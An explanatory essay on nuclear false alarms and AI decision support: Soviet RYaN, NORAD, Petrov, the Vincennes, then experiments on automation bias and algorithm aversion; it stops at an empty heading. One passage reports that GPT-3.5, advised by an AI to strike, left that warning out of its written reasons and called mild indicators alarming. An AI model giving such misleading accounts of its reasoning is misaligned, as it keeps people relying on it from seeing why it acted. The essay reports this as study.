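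In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began using a computer model that scored Soviet strength relative to that of the United States. The fullest public description is in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review for the White House that stayed secret until 2015. The model held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

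The model fixed American power at 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and comfortable at 70. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly blacked-out passage, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Advisory Board found no evidence that the leadership had made plans based on the score, and says its influence on their thinking is "not clear".

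KGB analysts assumed from the start that the United States might attack if it became strong enough, and the model measured only how strong it was. A score of 45 therefore did not mean a 45% chance of attack. The score would have been much the same whether or not Washington was planning a strike, so it was poor evidence of an attack (in terms of Bayes' rule, its likelihood ratio was close to 1).

The model could still have lowered the threshold for striking first. In American simulations that approximated it, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required after a surprise attack. Soviet leaders who believed such an estimate had a lot to lose by waiting. The Advisory Board suspects that the leaders found the model credible partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but this is a guess.

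The KGB also ran a worldwide search for signs of an attack, called RYaN after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, said the main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". He was in effect telling officers to accept more false alarms so that they would miss fewer attacks. In February 1983, Moscow told its officers in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. According to the Advisory Board, the officers in London who worked on RYaN did not believe an attack was near, but their office sent alarming reports anyway to satisfy headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was spying for Britain, called this a "vicious circle". As *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, retells it, Moscow was alarmed by the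 reports it had asked for and demanded more.

The signs were weak evidence of a coming attack. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) includes unusual numbers of official cars parked at the White House, officials leaving receptions early, cancelled trips, early returns from holiday and Sunday working. The full catalogue had 292 indicators. One emergency meeting about almost anything could produce all five of the signs listed here. If each is twice as likely before an attack as at other times, an analyst who sees all five and treats them as independent will multiply the odds of attack by 32. Because the signs can share a single cause, the correct factor may be little more than 2.

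*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a KGB general warning his East German colleagues not to let the number of indicators deceive them. The general also pointed out that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might set off only some of the indicators. Relying on the list could therefore lead to a missed attack as well as a false alarm.

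Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Like the Advisory Board, a CIA (1997) study judged that the Soviet war scare was closer to genuine fear than to propaganda. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues from East German files that RYaN did not start operating until 1984. If so, it can't have indicated that Able Archer 83, a November 1983 NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, was cover for an attack. Colom Piella also thinks the model that produced the score was probably a separate system, which Gordievsky and then Washington confused with RYaN.

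These accounts can be reconciled. Colom Piella accepts that the KGB sent out its collection orders in early 1983, and the vicious circle could have arisen without a computer. The fear also seems to have preceded the intelligence collection. According to the Advisory Board, the Soviet navy was already shortening the launch times of its missile submarines in 1980, a year before Andropov's speech. The scoring model was running by then and may have contributed to the fear, but early on the KGB was fairly optimistic that the Soviet position would improve. Most likely, officials already thought an attack was plausible and built a collection system that kept confirming that belief. This is mainly a change in belief. Officials took precautions, but nobody found out how sure they would have needed to be to strike.

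American analysts made a different mistake in May 1984. They knew little about how Soviet leaders thought, but declared that those leaders saw no "genuine danger of imminent conflict". The Advisory Board wanted analysts to give each interpretation two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the risk of wrongly rejecting it. This resembles the threshold rule, which also separates probability from the harm a wrong decision would cause.

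### The false warnings at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. According to Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the display matched what operators expected of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, because it came from a training tape. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, explains that test data had entered the live warning system by mistake. The warning also appeared at other command posts, which made a local fault seem unlikely, but all the screens depended on the same data, so their agreement was not further evidence of an attack.

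Missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Officers then checked the sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that satellite data had not confirmed the attack after six minutes. The radar sites detected no attack either. The National Security Archive says NORAD took eight minutes to reach its conclusion. On Blair's timetable, a president would be hearing strike options at about the ninth minute.

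Three more false warnings followed within two weeks in 1980. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, traces all three to one component in NORAD's computer system. The warning on 28 May lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. The one on 3 June lasted about half an hour. Kimball (2019) writes that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to tell him that computers were showing 2,200 missiles. An earlier account, the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), places that call in November 1979.

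The number 2,200 came from a test message. NORAD's computer tested its lines with messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the fault turned some of the zeros into twos. Engineers then changed the software to detect the error, but it did not do so immediately when the error recurred on 6 June. Some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

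In 1980 the checks worked because the fault was between the sensors and the screens. Officers could directly check the satellites and radars, which showed nothing unusual. If the fault had been in a satellite, they would have had to wait for the radars.

Base rates also helped, because duty officers had plenty of practice at seeing launches that were not attacks. According to a 1980 background paper published by the National Security Archive, there were 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, and officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were heading somewhere harmless. Officers had also seen sensor errors. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified a space object as a submarine-launched missile, and officers held a formal conference to assess the threat, according to the National Security Archive.

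Wright adds that low international tension made people sceptical of the alarm in November 1979. By June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were much worse, yet the same kind of check ended the alarm. This suggests the sensors mattered more than the level of tension, although by then people had also learned that the computer could be wrong.

Most of the military's actions fit a low threshold for precautions and a very high one for launching. *Time* reports that Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the automated parts of the system might mislead people again, but that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. Brown had every reason to reassure the president. However, Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, a defence of land-based missiles, also notes that Senate investigators found the warning system had never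 reached its top level, the missile attack conference.

On 3 June, Pacific Command aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, according to the Harvard Crimson's summary of *Report on Recent False Alerts* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). This is harder to explain than the other reactions that day. Perhaps the news had not reached them, or perhaps the procedure continued anyway. Neither explanation would mean that anyone had trusted the computer too much.

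### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

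Much of the story rests on what Petrov told journalists years later. He said that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He also distrusted the system because it was new, and the Advisory Board confirms that the satellites had only achieved full coverage of the American missile fields that year. His reasoning about the number was good, because a faulty detector is much more likely than a massive attack to produce a report of exactly five missiles. But it would have failed if the United States had launched a small strike at the Soviet leadership, which Moscow also feared.

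Petrov does not seem to have relied on a low base rate of attacks. US-Soviet relations were terrible, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and his government thought an attack increasingly possible.

The lack of any radar detection, which retellings often mention, can't have helped him much at first. Missiles from American silos take around half an hour to arrive, and the Advisory Board estimates that the radars on the Soviet border gave about 13 minutes' warning. For the first quarter of an hour, those radars would have detected nothing even in a real attack. Over-the-horizon radars might have detected a launch sooner.

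It is also doubtful that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch nuclear weapons. Probably no more than three political leaders did, and they would have expected confirmation before deciding. Petrov had to decide whether to report the warning as real, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had.

Whether belief or threshold explains Petrov's decision depends on which of his accounts one accepts. If the five missiles convinced him that the alarm was false, his belief in an attack was low and the decision was easy. But he also said that he had put the odds at about 50-50. In that case his threshold mattered, because he was unwilling to report an attack at even odds. Researchers have since built an experiment around his situation, in which they can ask participants for their beliefs before revealing the outcome.

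### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) give this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgement.

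The US Navy's 1988 investigation found that Aegis recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. An operator had also picked up a military code, probably from a different aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. The crew decided that they were facing an Iranian F-14 fighter and interpreted later information on that basis. They acted against correct data, but it isn't clear that they considered the data and rejected it. Some may have misread it or stopped looking at it.

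Airliners crossed the Gulf every day, so an aircraft there was ordinarily more likely to be civilian. But the Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats, and its crew had heard that F-14s were operating from the airport the aircraft had left. The threshold for firing was probably low too, because a year earlier Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, which had not defended itself. The investigators thought the captain had acted prudently on the information he had, which makes a mistaken belief that the aircraft was hostile the better explanation. But a lower threshold would also have made him more likely to fire, and the record isn't enough to separate the two effects.

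### What the record leaves out

These cases include five false alarms of nuclear attack, counting the three warnings of 1980 separately. None led to war, but that is limited evidence of safety, because even if each alarm had carried a 10% risk of war, the chance of avoiding war in all five would have been 59%. The record is also biased towards alarms that ended peacefully, since one that led to nuclear war might have left no archive and few historians to study it. The Vincennes case reflects the opposite bias, because investigators study a crew that kills 290 people much more closely than one that hesitates and lets an airliner pass.

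The nuclear warnings were all false, so an officer who dismissed them without looking would have been right every time. It is therefore impossible to tell from the record whether an officer who dismissed one used good judgement or habitually disbelieved warnings.

The American warning computers and Petrov's satellites reported missiles, and people had to work out what the reports meant. When the NORAD computers failed, officers could check the sensors directly. That would be harder if software merged the sensor data into a single assessment, and harder still if it also gave persuasive reasons for that assessment. RYaN is the closest of these cases to what militaries now want from AI, because it tried to infer an opponent's intentions from many weak signs. Its effect on the people in charge is also the hardest to establish, because the relevant Soviet archives are still closed.

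## How can the effect be studied without a nuclear war?

Unlike archival research, an experiment lets researchers give an AI assessment to only half the participants and ask everyone, before anyone acts, how likely an attack is. If participants are assigned at random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the assessment. Researchers use five methods, each of which reproduces a different part of a real crisis.

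| Method | What researchers vary | What they record | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment with a written crisis | A detail of the story, such as whether an AI assessment appears | Beliefs and choices | Whether that detail changes what individuals say they would do |
| Repeated judgement task | The source and accuracy of advice shown after a first answer | Answers before and after the advice | How far advice moves people, and whether following it was a mistake |
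| Wargame with random assignment | Whether a team has the AI | Discussion and moves over several turns | Whether the AI changes how a group reaches its decision |
| Virtual-reality simulation | Information, advice or options, and sometimes nothing | Actions during play, and an interview afterwards | How people behave amid noise and a running clock |
| Simulation played by language models | The model, its instructions or the scenario | Moves and written reasons | What a model would do or recommend |

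### Written crises and aircraft pictures

Survey experiments are a common way to study what people think about using nuclear weapons. In a typical one, Americans read about a war with Iran and say whether they would use a nuclear weapon to end it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) used a scenario that involved no AI. It varied the number of American troops a strike would save, and support for the strike rose with the number, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*.

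In *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, Tao describes an experiment with 113 participants. They read about five crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 early-warning indicators for each and a limit of 105 seconds. They estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and chose whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from an AI that had read the same indicators. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked mild, but the AI gave a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. One of the two groups with the AI had seen it make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis.

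This is close to Petrov's situation. Because Tao wrote the evidence, the AI could not have made anyone better informed. It is less clear whether following the AI was a bias, because a participant who had just watched it get four crises right had some reason to trust it on the fifth.

Repeated judgement tasks deal with this by using advice that can be checked. Kahn and colleagues asked people to decide ten times whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds, and part of the picture was obscured. After participants gave a first answer, a "team member" recommended an answer, and they could then change theirs. The researchers described the team member as an AI or a human analyst, and as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomly made the recommendation right or wrong. They counted automation bias and algorithm aversion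 only on the easier pictures, where participants could have worked out the answer themselves.

The design has two weaknesses. Participants could not revise their answers in rounds without a recommendation, so the study can't show how often they would have changed their minds anyway. Giving a first answer may also make people stick to it, whereas a warning officer might see the machine's recommendation at the same moment as the alarm.

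### Three measures

Suppose five officers estimate the chance of an attack and then see a software estimate of 80%. Any estimate above 50% counts as a verdict of "attack".

| Officer | First estimate | Final estimate | Verdict changed? | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | No | 0 |
| B | 20% | 35% | No | 0.25 |
| C | 40% | 60% | Yes | 0.5 |
| D | 40% | 80% | Yes | 1 |
| E | 60% | 70% | No | 0.5 |

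The switching rate is the share of answers that change after the advice, here two out of five, or 40%. It doesn't count B, whose estimate nearly doubled but whose answer stayed the same. The five include E, who agreed with the software from the start and so had nothing to switch. Without E, the rate is 50%. Comparing studies, or even parts of one paper, requires checking what each rate covers. Kahn and colleagues report switching rates of 14% for military cadets and 23% for the public in their summary statistics, but 6.5% and 11.6% in their comparison of conditions.

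Weight of advice picks up the smaller movements:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For B, this is (35 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.25. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0 and someone who adopts it scores 1. The five officers average 0.45.

The right weight depends on how much new evidence the software adds. If it only repeats data the officer has already used properly, the right weight is 0. If the chance of an attack was 50% beforehand, the officer's own evidence points to 70%, and software using independent sensors gives 80%, Bayes' rule gives about 90%, which is a weight of 2. A researcher who treated any weight above 1 as gullibility would therefore count the best answer as a mistake.

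The measure also understates large changes near zero. If an officer raises their estimate of the chance of attack from 1% to 10% after the software gives 91%, the weight is only 0.1, although the officer's odds of attack have risen elevenfold. The same formula applied to log odds gives 0.35.

Neither measure shows how sure people need to be before they act. For that, researchers record each participant's belief and decision, then fit a curve:

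chance of striking = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(p − h)))

Here p is the participant's estimate of the probability of attack, h is the value of p at which half of participants strike, and k is how steeply the curve rises. If 27% of people strike when they believe an attack is 60% likely, and 73% do at 70%, then h is 65%. An AI group with an h of 55% would have a threshold ten percentage points lower.

Tao's human participants had an h of about 61%, which is low for a decision to start a nuclear war. Tao fitted one curve to all of them, so the figure doesn't show whether the AI changed h. Finding out would require a separate curve for each group.

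### Teams, headsets and machines

In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues for experimental wargames. Researchers simplify the rules, change one factor, such as whether players have AI support, and run the game many more times than a traditional exercise would allow. A single game, such as the 1983 American exercise Proud Prophet, which ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, can't show what other players would have done. Survey respondents have no colleagues to debate with, and Rautenbach argues that wargame players behave more realistically than respondents do because their choices have consequences over several turns.

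That is plausible, but it requires many participants. Team members influence one another, so each game counts as only one observation. Sixty people in teams of five make only 12 games, six with the AI and six without.

Researchers can instead use virtual reality to put one person under pressure. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Borger (2021) describes playing it. A siren goes off in the Oval Office, and a military aide leads the player to an underground situation room. A voice reports that 299 missiles have been launched from Russia, probably at American missile silos, and that an estimated two million Americans are about to die. Meanwhile, a Secret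 Service officer talks about helicopters, and the national security adviser is stuck in traffic.

A general warns that the land-based missiles will be lost in 12 minutes and 44 seconds. The aide lays out three options, all of them strikes, which would kill 5–15 million, 10–25 million or 30–45 million Russians. Borger asked whether the warning might be a cyberattack, and the aides could not rule it out. He rejected all three options and ordered a strike to be launched only if the first warheads landed.

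Princeton SGS, the university programme that hosted the project, says Princeton students and Washington policy professionals took part in the data collection from September to December 2021. Weiner and Kütt later showed the simulation to politicians from both parties and more than 30 senior congressional staff, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*.

Most players launch, though accounts of how many differ. Kütt told Borger in 2021 that "only very few decided not to respond", while *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's interview with Weiner, puts the share who launch at two-thirds. The two figures may cover different groups, or count delayed strikes like Borger's differently. Weiner suspected that some people chose an option just to get the experience over with. CISAC's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), a summary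 of a talk by Weiner, reports that the work comprised one experiment and two controlled observations, and that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of the play and the interviews, scheduled for release in December 2025, so outsiders should be able to check the findings. A related paper on how the list of options affects choices was still a manuscript in early 2026, according to Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*.

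These results should be interpreted with caution. If everyone goes through the same scenario, a high launch rate could come from the clock, the siren, the three options, or the aide who asks how the player could face the country after failing to respond. Weiner, one of the designers, hoped both to study behaviour and to raise awareness of the dangers of American nuclear policy, according to Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*. Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, helped to pay for the project.

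Weiner has since tested one of these explanations in a survey experiment. Participants who saw "don't launch" listed as an option were more likely to choose it. Virtual reality seems most useful in this kind of work for suggesting causes that larger, simpler experiments can isolate. The simulation contains no AI, but it would be easy to add. Half the players could hear the general's assessment, and half could read the same assessment from a machine.

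Simulations played only by language models are the cheapest of the five methods. Tao gave the same survey to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, ten times per model in each of three conditions. The resulting 60 runs are more like two people answering 30 times each than 60 people answering once. Such runs can show what advice a model might give a leader, but not whether the leader would take it.

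### What could make the results misleading

No lives were at stake in any of these studies. Tao gives reasons why real stakes might increase or reduce automation bias. Frightened officials might check the evidence more carefully, or stress and complexity might make them rely more on the machine. They might also have years of good experience with the software, whereas Tao's participants had only four short crises. A headset can reproduce some of the stress. While wearing one, Borger took several minutes to remember that a president could order the siren turned off.

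The lack of stakes probably distorts people's thresholds for action more than their beliefs. People can estimate a probability seriously in a survey, but they face no consequences for saying that they would launch at 61%.

Most participants are also civilians, and the evidence on whether they can stand in for officials is fairly encouraging. Kertzer (2022) gathered experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The effect differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons (11.7%). Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* reports that this result survived many of their tests.

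Kertzer's result concerns how much a treatment changes people's answers. Officials could start out much less willing to use nuclear weapons, as Tao notes they may be, and still respond to an AI in the same way as the public. When elite samples are small, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the two groups respond alike. If researchers split 100 officials between two conditions and about 20% of them choose to strike, the margin of error on the effect is around 16 percentage points. If an AI raised strikes by 20 points among the public and 10 among officials, a study of that size would probably not detect the difference.

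Kahn and colleagues' comparison of cadets and civilians bears more directly on AI. They matched 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers less often, and the researchers think military training may partly explain this. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who are close to guessing ought to take more advice. The civilians also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets.

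Researchers can recruit real decision-makers to study the effect. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, a 2025 working paper listed by National Affairs, Smetana and colleagues ran a survey experiment on nuclear issues with British members of parliament and British and American government employees. The experiment tested the influence of public opinion and did not involve AI.

Small samples are a problem even in studies of civilians. Tao's percentages match 11 strikes among 35 people who had a consistently reliable AI and 3 among 34 who had none. This difference of eight people suggests an effect, but its size could be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

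Tao also had no group that received the same assessment from a human, and acknowledges that it might have been equally persuasive. Kahn and colleagues did include human advice, and the cadets followed it about as often as they followed the AI. European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) warns that decision-support systems introduce new forms of bias, but researchers can't tell whether a bias is new without comparing AI advice with human advice. This comparison is also more realistic than comparing AI advice with no advice, because a president without an AI could still consult a general.

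### The study that would answer the question best

The participants would be serving or recently retired officers and officials of the kind who staff warning centres and advise leaders, and a larger sample of the public would do the same tasks. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four groups. The first group would see only sensor data, the second would also see a human analyst's assessment, and the third would see the same assessment, word for word, from an AI with the same track record as the analyst. In the fourth group, the AI would also draw on a sensor that the participants could not see. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether people can tell new evidence from a repetition of the old.

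In one possible experiment, each participant would face many short simulated crises, including both attacks and false alarms, with AI advice that is sometimes wrong. The researchers would state the base rate of attacks and work out what Bayes' rule implies in each case. Half the participants would estimate the probability of an attack before and after seeing the advice. The other half would only choose an action, because asking for an estimate might change what people do. All participants could wait, check another sensor, raise the alert or strike, and some would have minutes to decide while others had an hour. Afterwards, they would rate how bad each possible mistake would have been.

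A study in which each person makes one decision needs about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in strikes from 10% to 20%. Four groups would require 800 officials, or 4,000 if teams of five made each decision. No government is likely to lend that many. Having each person judge many crises would reduce the number needed, but attacks would have to be far more common than in real life, and participants would learn to expect them. A more practical plan is to measure the effect in members of the public, check it in a smaller group of officials, and then run some wargames to see whether it persists when participants discuss their decisions.

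Tao's experiment presents a nuclear crisis and records both beliefs and decisions, but it includes no officials or human advice. Kahn and colleagues' experiment has future officers and a human analyst, but its participants identify aircraft and never decide whether to fire. The Nuclear Biscuit has policy professionals, a nuclear decision and a running clock, but no AI.

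## Do people follow machine advice that the evidence contradicts?

Some people do. In Tao's experiment on a crisis between the United States and North Korea, almost a third of the participants whose AI had previously been reliable ordered a nuclear first strike when it recommended one, although the other evidence suggested little danger. Fewer than one in ten participants without an AI ordered a first strike. Other experiments on how people respond to AI advice involve aircraft identification, conventional targeting or personal money, and the results of several conflict with Tao's.

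### A false warning about North Korea

Participants in each of Tao's five crises had a time limit that allowed about four seconds for each of the 25 indicators. Some were reassuring, such as "no abnormalities", and others were ominous, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean the North Koreans had switched to secure channels before an attack. Tao told the two groups with an AI that its assessments came from a language model trained on military and nuclear security data, but Tao had manipulated the assessments.

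In the fifth crisis, the AI's 67% warning and its recommendation to strike contradicted the mild indicators.

| Group | Strikes in the fifth crisis | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI had been right in all four earlier crises | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| AI had been badly wrong in one earlier crisis | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |

Tao's summary gives only percentages, so the counts are reconstructed. They are almost certainly right, because they add up to the 113 participants and reproduce the p-value of 0.967 that Tao reports for the difference between the last two groups.

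The result depends on only eight extra strikes in the group with the reliable AI. If two of those people had held back, the difference from the group without an AI would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second comparison, with the group whose AI had failed, makes a fluke less likely because that group's strike rate was low. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

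The participants were also unlike the staff of a warning centre. About two-thirds said they had no relevant expertise, and 9% had some connection to the military.

Someone who had four seconds to read each indicator could reasonably suspect that the AI had analysed the same indicators more carefully, even though it supposedly had no other information. That suspicion would justify moving some way towards 67%, but it is harder to see how it would justify starting a nuclear war.

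### Did belief or the threshold move?

Participants with the reliable AI thought a launch was significantly more likely than participants without an AI did, even though they could all see the same mild indicators. The group that had seen the AI fail showed no significant increase in this belief.

It is unknown whether the threshold also moved. Tao's human cut-off, the estimated chance of attack at which half the participants struck, was about 61%, but that figure combines people with and without an AI. The summary's other cut-off, about 54%, is for GPT-3.5, not for people with AI support. GPT-4's cut-off was about the same as the humans'.

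The change in belief could explain the extra strikes without any change in threshold. The AI's estimate of 67% was above the human cut-off of 61%, so a participant who adopted it would probably strike. People's estimates generally predicted their decisions well, and Tao's fitted curve classified 89.2% of the human decisions correctly. But a lower threshold in one group, in one crisis, would barely affect that pooled figure.

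The AI's recommendation to strike might also make a strike feel more acceptable to someone whose estimate of the danger had not changed. Everyone who saw the 67% also saw the recommendation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A repeat could show half the participants only the number.

Tao also ran the survey on two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without AI advice, neither model struck in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 struck in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine strikes, GPT-3.5 left the AI's warning out of its written explanation and described the mild indicators as alarming. People may also give misleading accounts of why they struck, so comparing groups is safer than asking participants for their reasons.

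### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested their hypothesis that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount. This pattern would be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

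The study used the aircraft identification task that Kahn and colleagues later gave to West Point cadets, in which people can change their answer after hearing advice. About 9,000 adults took part, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's AI background, using a short quiz and questions about how much the participant had heard about AI and used it. After adjusting for factors such as age and education, they estimated that people with the lowest score changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those in the middle of the scale and 16% for those at the top.

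That result measures how often people changed their answers, so although it resembles the predicted curve, it can't by itself show that the people at its peak relied on AI too much. The advice was right about half the time, and many of the changes were improvements. Horowitz and Kahn report a more informative result for participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among the changes that either corrected a mistake or introduced one, the share that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Participants who knew more about AI seem to have been better at judging when to follow the advice.

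The downward half of the curve also depends on relatively few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the published coefficients put the peak at about 0.42. For most participants, a little more AI background went with a little more reliance. The 16% seems to be the curve's value at a perfect score, which nobody achieved. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the same coefficients give about 19%, close to the figure for people with no AI background. The unadjusted averages also fall at higher scores, and start falling earlier, so the bend is probably real, but it is small.

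Horowitz and Kahn also did not assign AI knowledge at random. People who know about AI differ from other people in many ways, so teaching someone about AI might not change their reliance on it as the curve suggests. If it did, a short course for complete beginners could increase their reliance.

Skill at the task also mattered. People who got none of the five practice pictures right changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with a perfect score.

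Labelling the adviser an AI did not consistently make participants more likely to follow its advice. They changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public holds people and machines to different standards, and may regard even a partly tested machine as safer than a partly trained person.

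### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues compared their 236 cadets with 702 young members of the public from this nine-country sample. On the easier pictures, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

The paper also gives figures of 8.3% and 18.2% for what sounds like the same behaviour. The lower figures divide the mistakes by all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so there was no bad advice to follow. The higher figures come from a regression that uses only the trials with wrong advice. About half the advice was wrong, so the higher figures are roughly double the lower ones.

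| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of the half with wrong advice (approximate) | 8% | 18% |
| Regression estimate (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

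The regression figures are more useful because they measure how often people go along with a machine that is wrong. They probably still understate the gap. Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. The cadets did much better on the practice pictures, so their first answers were probably right more often, which gave wrong advice more chances to mislead them.

Most of the 229 cases in the last row must be ones in which a cadet already had the right answer, received matching advice from the AI, and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues describe the row as algorithm aversion, which would mean that both groups rejected correct advice in nearly half of all trials. But the 516 trials match the total number of easier rounds in which cadets had AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about 258 of them. If all 229 cases were rejections, the cadets' first answers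 would have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of those 258 rounds, yet they got 77% of the practice pictures right.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The study therefore doesn't support their conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias. A better measure would be how often people whose first answer was wrong kept it after receiving correct advice.

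The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice, but apparently about as likely to follow good advice. By subtraction from the same numbers, both groups changed their answers in very roughly one in ten of the trials with correct advice, although the cadets probably had fewer mistakes to correct. If the cadets had simply distrusted machines, they would have followed less of both kinds of advice.

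### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. All cadets learn about military technology and working with AI. Cadets scored 0.41 on AI background, against 0.25 for the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. Cadets also paid attention to how much the adviser had been tested, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%.

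However, in the regression, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, although five practice pictures are a crude test of skill. The survey did not measure whatever protected the cadets. It could have been their training or the kind of person West Point admits. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those the course director invited completed the survey.

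The difference between the public and the cadets could also be due to timing, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and by 2025 many students had seen a chatbot give wrong answers in a confident tone. Kahn and colleagues argue that the date matters little because recognising a wing shape is no easier than it was three years earlier. That is true, but the experiment tests how people respond to AI, and Kahn and colleagues accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from those extra years. Surveying the public again would show how much the date matters, and training a randomly chosen half of the cadets would show the effect of the training.

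### What serving officers say and do

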